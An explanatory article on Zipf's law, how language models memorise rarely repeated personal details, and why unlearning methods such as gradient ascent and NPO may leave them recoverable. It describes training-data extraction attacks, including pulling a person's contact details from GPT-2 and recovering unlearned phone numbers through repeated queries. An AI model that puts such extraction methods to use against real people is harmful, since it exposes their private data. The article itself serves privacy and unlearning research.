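# Zipf's law, rare facts in training data, and why unlearning leaves memorised personal details behind

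## What are Zipf's law, memorisation and unlearning?

Zipf's law describes how, in almost any long text, a few words appear constantly while most of the distinct words appear only a handful of times. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to predict text from enormous collections of it and retain some passages and details more or less intact, which researchers call memorisation. Unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen material from a model after training, for example when a person invokes the "right to be forgotten" under European data protection law. The huge number of rarely repeated items in training text might explain why models can still produce sensitive details after unlearning.

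In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) queried GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and obtained one person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. These details appeared on very few web pages, only one according to the paper's abstract and "just a few" according to its section on definitions. By contrast, the fact that Paris is the capital of France appears thousands of times across all kinds of sources, according to *The Silence of the Facts* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026).

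It is unclear which of the two would be harder to remove. The phone number might be easy to remove because so little text contains it. Or it might survive, because the model stored it as an isolated detail and nobody can list all the other details like it. The long-tail hypothesis is that personal details are mostly among the rarely repeated items, and that their rarity helps them outlast unlearning. The first part could be true even if the second is false, and Borisiuk and colleagues in fact found that popular facts were harder to remove.

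### From ranks to counts

Count every distinct word in a text and give rank 1 to the most frequent, rank 2 to the next, and so on. Zipf's law states that the word of rank r has frequency

f(r) = C / r^s

where C is a constant for the text and the exponent s is near 1 for words. With s = 1 the second word occurs half as often as the first and the tenth a tenth as often. The French stenographer Jean-Baptiste Estoup described the pattern in 1916, and the linguist George Kingsley Zipf popularised it in the 1930s, according to the history in Dębowski (2023), *Corrections of Zipf's and Heaps' Laws Derived from Hapax Rate Models*. The few very frequent items form the head of the distribution, and the very many infrequent ones its long tail.

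For privacy, the useful quantity is the number of items with a given count, which follows from rearranging the formula. An item occurs at least n times if its rank is at most (C/n)^(1/s), so there are (C/n)^(1/s) such items. Every distinct item occurs at least once, so the total number of distinct items is C^(1/s). Dividing by this total shows that the share of items that occur at least n times is n^(-1/s).

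When s = 1, the share of items that occur at least n times is 1/n, so the share that occurs exactly n times is 1/n − 1/(n+1), or 1/(n(n+1)). Half of all items therefore occur once, a sixth occur twice and a twelfth occur three times. Nine in ten occur fewer than ten times. Items that occur exactly once are called singletons (linguists say *hapax legomena*). Under the formula, the share of singletons falls as the exponent rises, from 58 per cent at s = 0.8 to 44 per cent at s = 1.2.

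Mentions are distributed quite differently from items. The sum of C/r from any rank to ten times that rank is about 2.3C, so each tenfold step in rank holds a similar share of all the text. For example, a million distinct items that follow the law with s = 1, with frequencies rounded down to whole numbers, produce about 14 million mentions. The ten most frequent items account for about 21 per cent of these mentions, and the 900,000 least frequent for about 14 per cent. Singletons make up half of the items but less than 4 per cent of the mentions. Whether a collection is "mostly rare" therefore depends on whether one counts items or text. A person who wants a phone number deleted cares about that one item, however little text it occupies.

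Real texts follow this arithmetic only loosely. *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* (Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral, 2016) fitted several versions of the law to 31,075 texts from Project Gutenberg. The version used above, in which the number of different words seen at least n times follows a power law, passed a statistical test of fit for about 40 per cent of the texts. A version in which the number seen exactly n times follows a power law passed for about 15 per cent.

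Text length is one reason for the misfit. In Davis (2019), *Types, Tokens, and Hapaxes*, singletons make up 55 per cent of the distinct words in William Blake's *Poems* but 32 per cent in the King James Bible, which is about 120 times as long. Davis concludes that a growing text passes through a phase in which the exact law holds. For English, Dębowski puts that phase at around 84,000 words, somewhat less than an average novel. In very large collections, the frequencies of the rarest words fall along a second, steeper slope. *Zipf’s, Heaps’ and Taylor’s Laws are Determined by the Expansion* presents Gutenberg data in which this slope has an exponent above two. The one-half figure is a reference point, and it should be checked by counting singletons before it is applied to web-scale text.

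Mandelbrot's correction to Zipf's law replaces the rank r with r + q, where q is a fitted constant, which bends the curve at the most frequent ranks. Under Heaps' law, the number of distinct items grows as a power of the text's length, with an exponent below one, so more text keeps adding new items but at a slowing rate. Whether facts and personal details follow any of these laws as words do is a separate empirical question.

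### Memorisation and extraction

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines memorisation as the encoding of specific training sequences in a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so that the model assigns those sequences very high probability. Extraction, a narrower term, means getting the model to output such a sequence. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) treats successful extraction as evidence of memorisation, but allows that other ways of examining a model may also reveal memorised text.

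The usual test for memorisation uses 100 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) from the training data. The tester gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50. A finer version calculates the probability of that continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. This gives a measurement even for passages the model would rarely produce.

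A match alone is weak evidence of memorisation, because a capable model can guess ordinary prose. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore compare training text with similar text that the model cannot have memorised. They took Wikipedia passages from before and after the training cutoff of OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data. The model reproduced 10-token continuations for 7.54 per cent of the training passages, against a false-positive rate of 1.84 per cent calibrated on the newer passages. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore the model guessing predictable text. At 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent.

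Phone numbers are a difficult case because they are as short as the unreliable 10-token continuations but far less predictable than prose. The fair baseline is how readily the model produces comparable numbers that were not in its training data, and that baseline should be very low.

Cooper and colleagues count a sequence as extractably memorised only if it beats the baseline and would almost certainly appear within a realistic number of tries. If a model outputs a sequence with probability p on each try, the chance of getting it at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, 68.5 per cent of the book beat the baseline, but only 12.3 per cent could be extracted verbatim within 100,000 tries. Because a model can hold a great deal that sampling does not reveal, an unlearning test that samples a few answers and finds nothing is weak evidence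 that the material is gone.

Carlini and colleagues also graded memorisation by rarity. A string is *k-eidetic memorised* if someone can extract it from the model and it appears in at most k training documents. Smaller values of k are more worrying. The definition counts documents, so a number printed five times on one page still has k = 1. The model may also process that page many times. GPT-2's training ran through its dataset about twelve times, so even a string printed once on a single page had about a dozen chances to be memorised.

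All of this concerns exact strings, which is different from recalling a fact. When Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-2 a street address in San Francisco, it supplied a correct zip code for the city. They accept this as memorisation in an abstract sense, but set it aside to study unintended cases. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) distinguish research that treats memorised text as a privacy threat from research that treats stored knowledge as an asset and measures how much of it a model has.

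Personal details can be memorised both as strings and as facts. A model might complete the line of a contact page that contains someone's number, or it might give the number in answer to a newly worded question, but a model that can do one cannot always do the other. To test for memorised strings, researchers look for exact or near-exact matches. To test for facts, they ask questions and often score the answers with ROUGE-L, a measure from 0 to 1 of overlap with the correct answer. An unlearning method that passes the string test may still fail the question test.

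### Unlearning and its objectives

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) divides the training data into a forget set, which the model should unlearn, and a retain set, which is everything else. A perfectly unlearned model behaves like one trained from scratch on the retain set alone. The retrained model may still know some facts from the forget set, such as a phone number that also appears on a page in the retain set.

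Retraining a large model for every deletion request costs too much, so researchers adjust the existing weights instead. They write the task as a quantity to minimise, in the form that *Simplicity Prevails* (2024) gives as standard:

L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

The first term falls as the model loses the targeted material, and the second falls as it performs better on the retain set. The weight λ sets the balance between them. Below, p is the probability the current model assigns to the correct answer, and p₀ is the probability the original model assigned to it.

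**Gradient ascent** uses the forget term alone:

L = average of log p over the forget set

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by lowering log p instead of raising it. Jang and colleagues were the first to apply it to chosen token sequences in language models, and they reported little damage to the larger models. But log p has no lower bound. Zhang and colleagues show on a simple classifier that the push on the weights stays the same size even after the model has stopped predicting the answer, so the model keeps drifting away from where it started. In their experiments, performance on everything else soon fell to zero and the output turned to gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

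**Gradient difference** adds ordinary training on the retain set:

L = average of log p over the forget set − λ · average of log p over the retain set

This anchors the model to useful knowledge, although the first term still has no lower limit.

**Negative preference optimisation** (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, changes the forget term itself:

L_forget = (2/β) · average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β) over the forget set

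The constant β is positive, and the loss cannot fall below zero. Differentiating the loss shows that NPO pushes each example in the same direction as gradient ascent, multiplied by 2(p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β). The multiplier starts at 1, when p equals p₀, and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 1, an answer whose probability has dropped a hundredfold receives about 2 per cent of the push that gradient ascent would give it. As β approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that progress towards collapse is exponentially slower under NPO than under gradient ascent.

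**Representation misdirection** (RMU) works on a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally for each token. In the notation of Borisiuk and colleagues, with h for the current state and h₀ for the original model's state,

L_forget = average of ‖h − c·u‖² over the forget set

L_retain = average of ‖h − h₀‖² over the retain set

Here u is typically a random vector and c sets its length. Training pushes the internal representation of the forget text towards an arbitrary point and keeps the representation of other text where it was. No term includes the probability of the answer.

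**Refusal training** teaches the model to answer "I don't know" to questions from the forget set. The simplest version trains it on that reply directly, while a preference-based version rewards the reply over the original answer. According to *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025), the preference-based loss is bounded but can make the model say it doesn't know the answers to retain questions as well. Training a new reply to one set of questions may also leave the original answer stored in the model, where other prompts could still retrieve it.

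None of these formulas includes the number of times a fact occurred in the training data. NPO comes closest, because p₀ partly reflects how strongly the original model had learned the answer. Borisiuk and colleagues argue that applying the same unlearning strength to every fact can leave some facts recoverable while destroying unrelated knowledge around others.

### Residual recall

Residual recall is targeted content that someone can still obtain from a model after unlearning. The NPO arithmetic shows how it can arise even when the method hasn't failed outright. Suppose the original model gave a phone number with probability 0.9 and unlearning cut this a hundredfold, to 0.009. A single query would rarely reveal the number, but by the formula for repeated tries, about 330 queries would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

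A test of unlearning needs a threshold to separate what a model still remembers from what it can guess. Jang and colleagues set theirs using two scores. Memorisation accuracy is the share of tokens in a sequence that match the model's top prediction. For extraction likelihood, they give the model beginnings of different lengths from the sequence and average the overlap between its continuations and the true ones. They call a sequence forgotten once both scores are no higher than the average for text outside the training data.

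That rule works for ordinary passages but is too lenient for personal identifiers, such as names, email addresses and phone numbers. Average text contains many predictable words, so a string of digits could score below that average even if the model reproduces it far more accurately than an unfamiliar string. Cooper and colleagues' matched comparison suits these cases better because it tests whether the deleted number is any easier to obtain than similar numbers the model never trained on.

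### Three meanings of "rare"

Writers on this subject use "rare" for at least three properties, and they often cite evidence about one to support a claim about another.

The most common meaning of "rare" is **few copies**. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) contrasts a common word, whose memorisation matters little, with a unique name and phone number found in a few documents. This meaning is still ambiguous, because one can count exact copies of a text (its duplicate count) or statements of a fact in any wording (its fact frequency). A fact may appear in thousands of differently worded sentences, each of which occurs only once.

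Counting how often a fact is stated is laborious, so many researchers use popularity as a proxy. Borisiuk and colleagues, for instance, rank facts by the monthly Wikipedia page views of their subjects. Page views measure readers' interest, and even the least viewed subject in such a ranking has a Wikipedia article, so the ranking would not include a private person's phone number.

"Rare" can also mean **atypical content**, which is unlike most of the training data, however many copies of it there are. A long random identifier is atypical even if it is pasted into thousands of software files. A phone number in the usual format on a standard contact page has few copies, but its format and surroundings are typical.

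Finally, an example may belong to a **small group**, such as speakers of a language with little text online or patients with an uncommon disease. The group supplies a tiny part of the data, though each member's details may occur many times and look much like everyone else's. Unlearning can then fail for nearly everyone in the group while the average over the whole forget set still looks good.

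## Does the frequency of facts and personal details follow Zipf's law?

Facts are harder to count than words. A program can find nearly every word in an English text by splitting it at the spaces, but writers can state the same fact in many wordings, and a private person may share a name with thousands of others. Researchers have therefore counted what they could identify: tokens, well-known entities, pairs of entities, names in small collections, and copied passages. In nearly every case a few items are very common and most are much rarer. This pattern alone doesn't show that the counts follow Zipf's law, with one exponent from the most common items to the rarest. Figures such as "half of all items occur once" depend on whether they do.

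### Tokens, and what a straight line proves

Language models read text as tokens, which most developers choose by byte pair encoding. This method starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. In *Pre-trained Models Perform the Best When Token Distributions Follow Zipf's Law*, He, Zeng and Jiang (2025) built vocabularies of 2,000 to 50,000 tokens from English text and plotted each token's frequency against its rank on logarithmic axes, where Zipf's law is a straight line with slope −s. They measured how straight each plot was with R², the share of the variation in log frequency that a fitted line accounts for. R² rose from 0.69 at 2,000 tokens to 0.94 at 40,000.

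We can't infer from token frequencies that personal details follow Zipf's law. Byte pair encoding breaks rare words into common pieces, so a phone number that occurs once in the corpus becomes a few groups of digits that each occur very often. Token frequencies could therefore follow Zipf's law closely whatever the distribution of phone numbers.

R² is also a lenient test. Ranking puts the items in order of frequency, so the plot can only go down, and a straight line fits most falling curves fairly well. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the counts follow the ordinary bell curve, has no fixed exponent, and its log-log plot bends steadily downwards. Yet a line fitted to a large lognormal sample has an R² of about 0.82, however wide the bell curve is. Fitting only the most frequent tenth of the items raises R² to about 0.99. For comparison, the tokens in He, Zeng and Jiang's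 experiment had an R² of 0.83 with a vocabulary of 10,000.

Power laws and lognormals are both heavy-tailed, which means that very large counts occur far more often than they would under a bell curve. In statistics, this "tail" is the end of the distribution with the largest counts, which is the head of Zipf's ranking. Evidence that a distribution is heavy-tailed is therefore mostly evidence about its most frequent items.

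Clauset, Shalizi and Newman set out a stricter procedure in 2009. As He, Zeng and Jiang summarise it, the procedure estimates the exponent by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the observed counts most probable, and then measures the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions. A full comparison also fits alternatives such as the lognormal and checks which makes the counts most probable, because the same data may pass tests for more than one distribution. He, Zeng and Jiang still used the straight-line fit, partly because the largest-gap measure is insensitive to the ends of the distribution. Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues ran formal tests of fit on words in books, but none of the studies below reports such a test for entities, facts or personal identifiers.

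### Countries and other well-known entities

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the pretraining corpus of the open OLMo 2 models, combining the counts for each one's different names. China has 441 million mentions, France 212 million, Brazil 67 million and Luxembourg 6.8 million. They call the distribution Zipfian based on a plot and give no exponent.

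Their appendix does contain three summary statistics that allow a rough check. One is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all countries have equal counts and approaches 1 when a single country has nearly all the mentions. The other two are ratios between the counts of frequent and infrequent countries. The table compares these statistics with the values a power law and a lognormal would give for 215 items, with each distribution adjusted to match the Gini coefficient.

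| | Counted | Power law, s about 1.2 | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 95th percentile divided by 5th percentile | 470 | about 30 | about 270 |
| Most mentioned divided by least mentioned | 8,600 | about 540 | about 13,000 |

The power law underestimates both ratios by a factor of about 16, while the lognormal is within a factor of two. With the textbook exponent of 1, the most mentioned country would have only 215 times as many mentions as the least mentioned. Raising the exponent doesn't help, because the last row requires an s of about 1.7 and the middle row about 2.1, and either value would make the Gini coefficient too high. Three summary figures can't replace a fit to all 215 counts, but they suggest that mentions of countries, though very unequal, follow a curve that bends downwards rather than a power law with a single exponent.

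Countries are also an unusual set of items, because there are few of them and all are much better known than a typical private person. The most mentioned country has at least China's 441 million mentions, so the ratio of 8,600 implies that even the least mentioned has more than 50,000. Chan and colleagues also counted mentions of notable people in a sample of about a billion tokens that they used to train small models. The most mentioned person appeared 9,598 times and the least mentioned not at all, while countries in the same sample ranged from 26 to 165,998 mentions.

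He, He and colleagues (2025) made a much larger count in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*. They searched Dolma, an 11-terabyte corpus built for the OLMo models, for the names of entities in Wikidata5M, a subset of the structured database Wikidata. About two-thirds of the entities with English names had fewer than 1,000 mentions, and about 5 per cent had more than 100,000.

Under Zipf's law with s = 1, one entity in a thousand would reach 1,000 mentions, but in Dolma about one in three does. No other single exponent fits the whole range either. The share of entities that reach a given number of mentions falls from a third at 1,000 mentions to a twentieth at 100,000, which corresponds to an s of about 2.4. The drop in that share between one mention and 1,000 corresponds to an s of at least 6. As with the countries, the curve is steeper at the rare end than at the frequent end.

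Part of the explanation is that editors mostly create Wikidata entries for people and places that already appear in published sources, so the list leaves out most of the people who are barely mentioned anywhere. We therefore can't infer the shape of the tail for private persons from famous entities. If mentions of all people followed Zipf's law with s = 1, a study restricted to people with at least 1,000 mentions would cover only 0.1% of them. Many distributions could fit that group equally well but imply different frequencies for everyone else, including different numbers of people who appear exactly once.

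### How researchers count a fact

A fact involves at least two things, such as a person and a birthplace, and how often each appears is a poor guide to how often they appear together. He et al. found about a thousand marriages in Wikidata5M in which one spouse's name occurs at least 100,000 times in Dolma and the other's fewer than 1,000 times. Text that names both spouses can't be more common than text that names the obscure one. Similarly, a celebrity's name may be very common in the data while their home address appears on only one page.

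The simplest counting method is **string matching**, which He and colleagues used. A program searches for every known name of an entity and adds up the results. This is fast and repeatable, but it can count the first name Jordan as a mention of the country. It also misses misspellings, pronouns and descriptions such as "the prime minister". These errors matter most for rare entities. A few thousand false matches barely change the count for France, but they can move an obscure village with a common name out of the tail. He and colleagues also kept only names written in unaccented Latin characters and dropped entities with no such name, so groups whose names use other characters are under-represented.

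**Entity linking** tries to resolve the ambiguity by using the surrounding words to decide which database entry each name refers to. For *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues ran an entity linker over 2.1 terabytes of text, including the web corpora C4 and OpenWebText and a mixed collection called The Pile. This took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. A linker can recognise only entities in its database, so it misses nearly all private individuals or, worse, attributes their mentions to a famous namesake.

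Neither method finds facts by itself, so researchers use **co-occurrence**. They count how often two entities appear near each other and assume that the text states the relation between them. Kandpal and colleagues counted entities that appeared anywhere in the same document. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They then checked 300 matched documents by hand. A third contained enough information to answer the question, 27 per cent contained something relevant, and 40 per cent contained nothing useful. A document count can therefore be about three times the number of documents that answer the question.

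Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, used a narrower window, counting a fact each time both of its entities appeared in the same sentence of English Wikipedia, after reducing words to their dictionary forms and allowing for alternative names. This excludes documents in which the two names are paragraphs apart, but it misses facts stated over two sentences, such as when one sentence names Dante and the next says "he was born in Florence". It also counts sentences that contain both names but say something else or deny the relation. Christoph and colleagues acknowledge that their method can confuse entities and relations, and suggest entity linking as an improvement.

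The curve they fitted to their results implies that small models answered about 12 per cent of the questions correctly even when the counter had found no sentence stating the fact. The test was multiple choice, so guessing explains some of this, and statements that the counter missed may explain some of the rest.

All these errors affect the shape of the tail more than the head. Kandpal and colleagues discarded every question whose entities never appeared together, because they reasoned that a zero probably meant a linking mistake. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it removes the bottom of the distribution. When a question mentioned several entities, they also chose the one that appeared most often with the answer, which raises the counts.

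The choice of facts has an even larger effect. Kandpal and colleagues took theirs from quiz questions, many of which concern facts with between 100 and 100,000 matching documents. If all facts followed Zipf's law with s = 1, only 1 per cent would fall in that range. Quiz writers avoid questions that nobody could answer, so a histogram of quiz facts reflects their choices as well as the content of the web. Christoph and colleagues tested facts from an existing benchmark, and the median fact appeared in roughly eight to sixteen Wikipedia sentences. Both groups published histograms of their counts, but neither fitted a power law to them.

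The head of the distribution is easier to see. Kandpal and colleagues sampled 100 quiz questions from each tenfold frequency band and removed every matching document from C4, which deleted about 30 per cent of the corpus. Some were false matches, but the figure shows how much text a few hundred pairs of well-known entities can account for.

### Popularity proxies

He et al. tested one proxy for an entity's popularity, the number of Wikidata statements in which it appears. For every entity in Wikidata5M, they compared the logarithm of this number with the logarithm of the entity's mentions in Dolma. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, was 0.291, so one logarithm accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in the other. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings, was 0.255.

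Some of this disagreement comes from string matching, which greatly overcounts mentions in Dolma of an entity whose name is also an ordinary word. The two numbers also measure different things. A small town gains a Wikidata statement each time an editor records it as someone's birthplace, even if hardly anyone writes about the town.

Counts from one large text collection are a better stand-in for counts from another, at least for the kind of fact that appears in quizzes. Kandpal and colleagues ranked quiz facts by the number of matching documents in each of five collections. The rankings from the four larger collections had Spearman correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 with one another, and the ranking from Wikipedia had correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 with those four.

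Neither comparison included page views, the proxy that some unlearning benchmarks use, so page views could track training text better or worse than Wikidata statements do. Even a perfect correlation would only rank the entities correctly, without showing how many occur once.

### Names, email addresses and phone numbers

*Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a measured distribution for private persons. Lukas and colleagues used software to label the names in three text collections, on which they then trained models. The software found 16,133 distinct personal names in 118,161 passages from European Court of Human Rights cases. They state that the repetitions follow a power law with a mean of 4.66, and that at least 90 per cent of the names occur fewer than three times. They don't report an exponent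 or a test of fit.

These figures describe a long tail, but they don't match the simple form of Zipf's law. Under that law, the share of names that occur at least n times is n^(-1/s), and the mean number of occurrences is the sum of these shares over all n. If only a tenth of the names occur three times or more, then 3^(-1/s) = 0.1, which gives s of about 0.48 and a mean of about 1.6. The actual mean is nearly three times as high. For the mean to be that high, the most frequent tenth of the names must average roughly 30 to 40 occurrences each and account for more than 60 per cent of all mentions. A power law might still describe the names above some minimum count.

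The second collection is emails from the energy company Enron, in which 105,880 distinct names appear an average of 11.68 times each. For N distinct items and s = 1, Zipf's law gives a mean of about ln N + 0.15, or 11.7 here. The match is probably a coincidence. Many of the Enron names are first names alone, so the count for "John" combines every John in the company. The same formula gives about 10 for the court names and for the third collection, reviews of health services on the website Yelp, but the actual means are about half that.

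Each passage in the court records collection is one numbered paragraph of a case, so a person mentioned throughout a single judgment can appear dozens of times. Some judgments identify people by initials, which different people can share. All three collections are tiny compared with a pretraining corpus.

The best figures at web scale are totals. In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) searched ten corpora for text in the format of an email address or phone number. They checked 100 random matches of each kind by hand in each corpus. The table gives their estimated totals for six of the corpora and the percentage of checked matches that were correct.

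| Corpus | Email addresses | Correct | Phone numbers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 364,000 | 99% | 533,000 | 87% |
| C4 | 7.6 million | 99% | 19.7 million | 92% |
| The Pile | 19.8 million | 43% | 38 million | 65% |
| RedPajama | 35.2 million | 100% | 70.2 million | 94% |
| OSCAR | 62.8 million | 100% | 107 million | 91% |
| mC4-en | 201 million | 92% | 4 billion | 66% |

Corpora differ in the density of personal identifiers as well as the total. C4 has about 130 phone-number matches per million tokens, while mC4-en, a much larger web corpus, has nearly 1,500. Filtering and the choice of sources therefore change the density by a factor of ten or more.

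These are counts of matches, so they don't show how often each identifier repeats. The 19.7 million matches in C4 could be nearly 20 million different phone numbers that appear once each, or a smaller set of business lines repeated across thousands of pages, together with a long tail of private numbers. Many of the numbers will belong to companies and public offices. To test whether phone numbers follow Zipf's law, someone would have to group identical numbers, after removing differences in spacing and country codes, and report how many occur once, twice and so on.

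### Copied text and deduplication

Whole passages are easier to count than facts because a computer can compare them exactly. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) counted how often each 400-character sequence occurs in OpenWebText and C4. Both datasets contain millions of sequences with ten or more copies, and some sequences have tens of thousands. These counts overstate the number of separate copied texts, because one 1,000-character passage contains 601 overlapping 400-character sequences. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel did not fit a power-law exponent to the counts.

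Elazar and colleagues counted copies of entire documents, which allows another check on Zipf's law. In The Pile, 139 million of the 211 million documents have at least one exact copy, and they form 64.6 million groups of identical texts. The other 72 million or so documents occur once and make up 53 per cent of the distinct texts, very close to the one-half that Zipf's law gives for s = 1. But the law also predicts that the most common of N distinct texts occurs N^s times, which here means tens of millions, while the most common document in The Pile occurs about 3,800 times. The share of texts that occur once is close to the law's prediction because The Pile's creators deliberately included some sources more than once.

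LAION-2B-en, a collection of image captions, departs from the law in the other direction. About 76 per cent of its distinct captions occur once. Under the law, that share would imply an exponent of about 0.49 and about 30,000 copies of the most common caption, but "Front Cover" occurs about a million times. A share of singletons close to the expected value is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the curve follows the law, as is a straight line through the most common items.

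Deduplication, the removal of repeated text before training, changes the curve again. Most developers of web corpora remove exact copies of whole documents. Each document then appears only once, so the part of the curve that came from duplicate documents disappears. The effect on a detail inside the documents depends on why that detail was repeated. Suppose that one phone number is on a single page with 20 exact mirrors, and another is at the foot of 20 different messages. After deduplication, the first number appears once, while the second still appears 20 times.

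A stricter method removes repeated passages from documents that otherwise differ. In the version of C4 that Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel tested, it removed exact repeats of at least 50 tokens. A name with a phone number and an email address is often shorter than that, so it can survive. Differently worded statements of the same fact also survive. Deduplication can therefore flatten the distribution of duplicate counts while barely changing how often each fact appears.

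Email signatures are the clearest way for a private detail to leave the long tail. The Enron emails that Lukas and colleagues used typically end with the sender's name and contact details, such as a work address, phone number and homepage. An employee who sent 500 emails signed this way would leave 500 copies of their phone number, each below a different message, but would still rank near the bottom on any popularity proxy.

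Boilerplate, the standard text that websites repeat on every page, works in the same way. The most frequent document in the web corpus OSCAR is a login notice, with 1.8 million copies. If a site's footer contains its owner's mobile number, the number appears on every page. Mirrored pages add more copies, and an exact comparison of whole documents misses these if they differ even by a date or an advertisement.

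Templates can also lengthen the tail. In C4, Elazar and colleagues found clusters of near-identical pages from a site that looks up the owners of phone numbers, each page with its own number. Exact deduplication does not remove these pages because no two are identical. Such a site adds many numbers that may occur nowhere else, surrounded by very typical text. If several competing sites list the same numbers, each number appears more than once in the data, even though hardly anyone has looked it up.

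There is strong evidence that facts and personal details occur with very unequal frequencies, since it comes from different kinds of item, several corpora and unrelated counting methods. A single Zipf exponent for facts is not established, because none of these studies fits one, and where the published figures allow a check, no single exponent matches both the frequent and the rare items. For personal identifiers on the web, even the share that occur only once is unknown. It is safe to assume that a large corpus contains a great many rarely repeated personal details. It is not safe to assume that half of them occur once, or that any particular private detail is among the rare ones.

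## Why would a model store something it saw only once?

Storing details that occur only once in the training data may make a model more accurate, because some of them will turn up again and a single occurrence doesn't show which. Others, such as a phone number from a single web page, take up capacity and will almost never help to predict other text. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) builds on this observation and proves that, when data have a long tail, a learner is less accurate than it could be if it doesn't memorise items that occur once. The theory concerns classification, in which a model assigns a label such as "bird" to an input such as a photograph, and researchers disagree about how much of it applies to language models.

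### Subpopulations and the memorisation score

Feldman treats the data for each label as a mixture of many subpopulations. Photographs labelled "bird" might include robins at a feeder, gulls in flight and penguins seen from behind. A few subpopulations are common and most are rare, as in Zipf's law. The learner may have information about roughly how unequal the frequencies are, but not about which subpopulation has which frequency. It can't reliably label examples from a subpopulation until it has trained on at least one of them.

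The memorisation score measures how much a model's answer on a training example depends on that one example:

mem(i) = Pr[correct on example i after training on all the data] − Pr[correct on example i after training on all the data except i]

The probabilities account for randomness in training, such as the starting weights. If 95 per cent of models trained with a photograph label it correctly, but only 10 per cent of models trained without it do, the photograph's score is 0.85. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised when the score exceeds a fixed threshold such as 0.5.

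A model may know a fact well even though no single example has a high score for it. Any one page that names the capital of France scores near zero because so many other pages name it too, while a page with a unique detail can have a high score. Retraining without an example lowers the probability of a correct answer to the score's second term, so the score is the drop that perfect unlearning of that example would produce.

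### The price of ignoring singletons

Feldman's main theorem, in the version for singletons, states that

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons the model gets wrong

The lowest achievable error is that of the best possible algorithm given the same data. It is above zero because some subpopulations never appear in training. The factor τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that exactly one of the n training examples came from it:

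τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation and E is an average. The denominator reflects the chance of seeing the subpopulation exactly once. The extra α in the numerator is the chance that the next example also comes from that subpopulation. Each singleton that the model gets wrong therefore adds τ₁ to its expected error.

A small case adapted from Feldman shows the effect. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and two equally likely labels, and one subpopulation's label gives no hint about another's. Half of the data comes from 500 uncommon subpopulations and half from 500,000 extremely rare ones.

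| | Uncommon | Extremely rare |
|---|---|---|
| Subpopulations | 500 | 500,000 |
| Frequency of each | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected singletons in the training data | 184 | 500 |
| Share of future examples from the same subpopulations as these singletons | 18.4% | 0.05% |

An algorithm that memorises everything has an error of about 34 per cent, because 68 per cent of future examples come from subpopulations it has never seen and half of its guesses about them are wrong. An algorithm that ignores subpopulations it saw only once has to guess on those as well, which raises its error to about 43 per cent.

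Almost all of this loss comes from the 184 uncommon singletons. An algorithm that could ignore only the other 500 would lose about 0.025 percentage points. But all 684 singletons occur once, so the algorithm can't use their counts to separate them. To keep the useful 27 per cent, it must also store the useless 73 per cent. Feldman calls the two kinds "atypical" and "outlier", referring to the frequency of the subpopulation, not to how unusual the content looks.

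Feldman also calculates the added error under Zipf's law with s = 1, for 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples. About 17 per cent of the examples are singletons and τ₁ is about 0.47/n, so getting every singleton wrong would add 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points, to the error. With ten labels, random guesses are right a tenth of the time, which reduces the increase to about 7 points. The lowest achievable error in this case is about 15 per cent.

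The argument requires a good share of the data to come from subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n. The distribution doesn't have to be exactly Zipfian, which matters because no single exponent seems to fit facts. Feldman shows that if every subpopulation's frequency is far above or far below 1/n, ignoring singletons barely increases the model's error on new data, however many singletons there are.

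Suppose a web page names the mayor of a small village and gives a resident's mobile number, and each detail occurs once in the training data. Other pages may well mention the mayor, but the number will probably never appear again. In Feldman's model, the learner has only the counts, so it must store both details. A real system has more information, because the format of a phone number suggests that the digits won't be useful elsewhere. The theory therefore explains why training doesn't discard private details automatically, but it doesn't imply that filtering out phone numbers beforehand would reduce accuracy.

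### Irrelevant details

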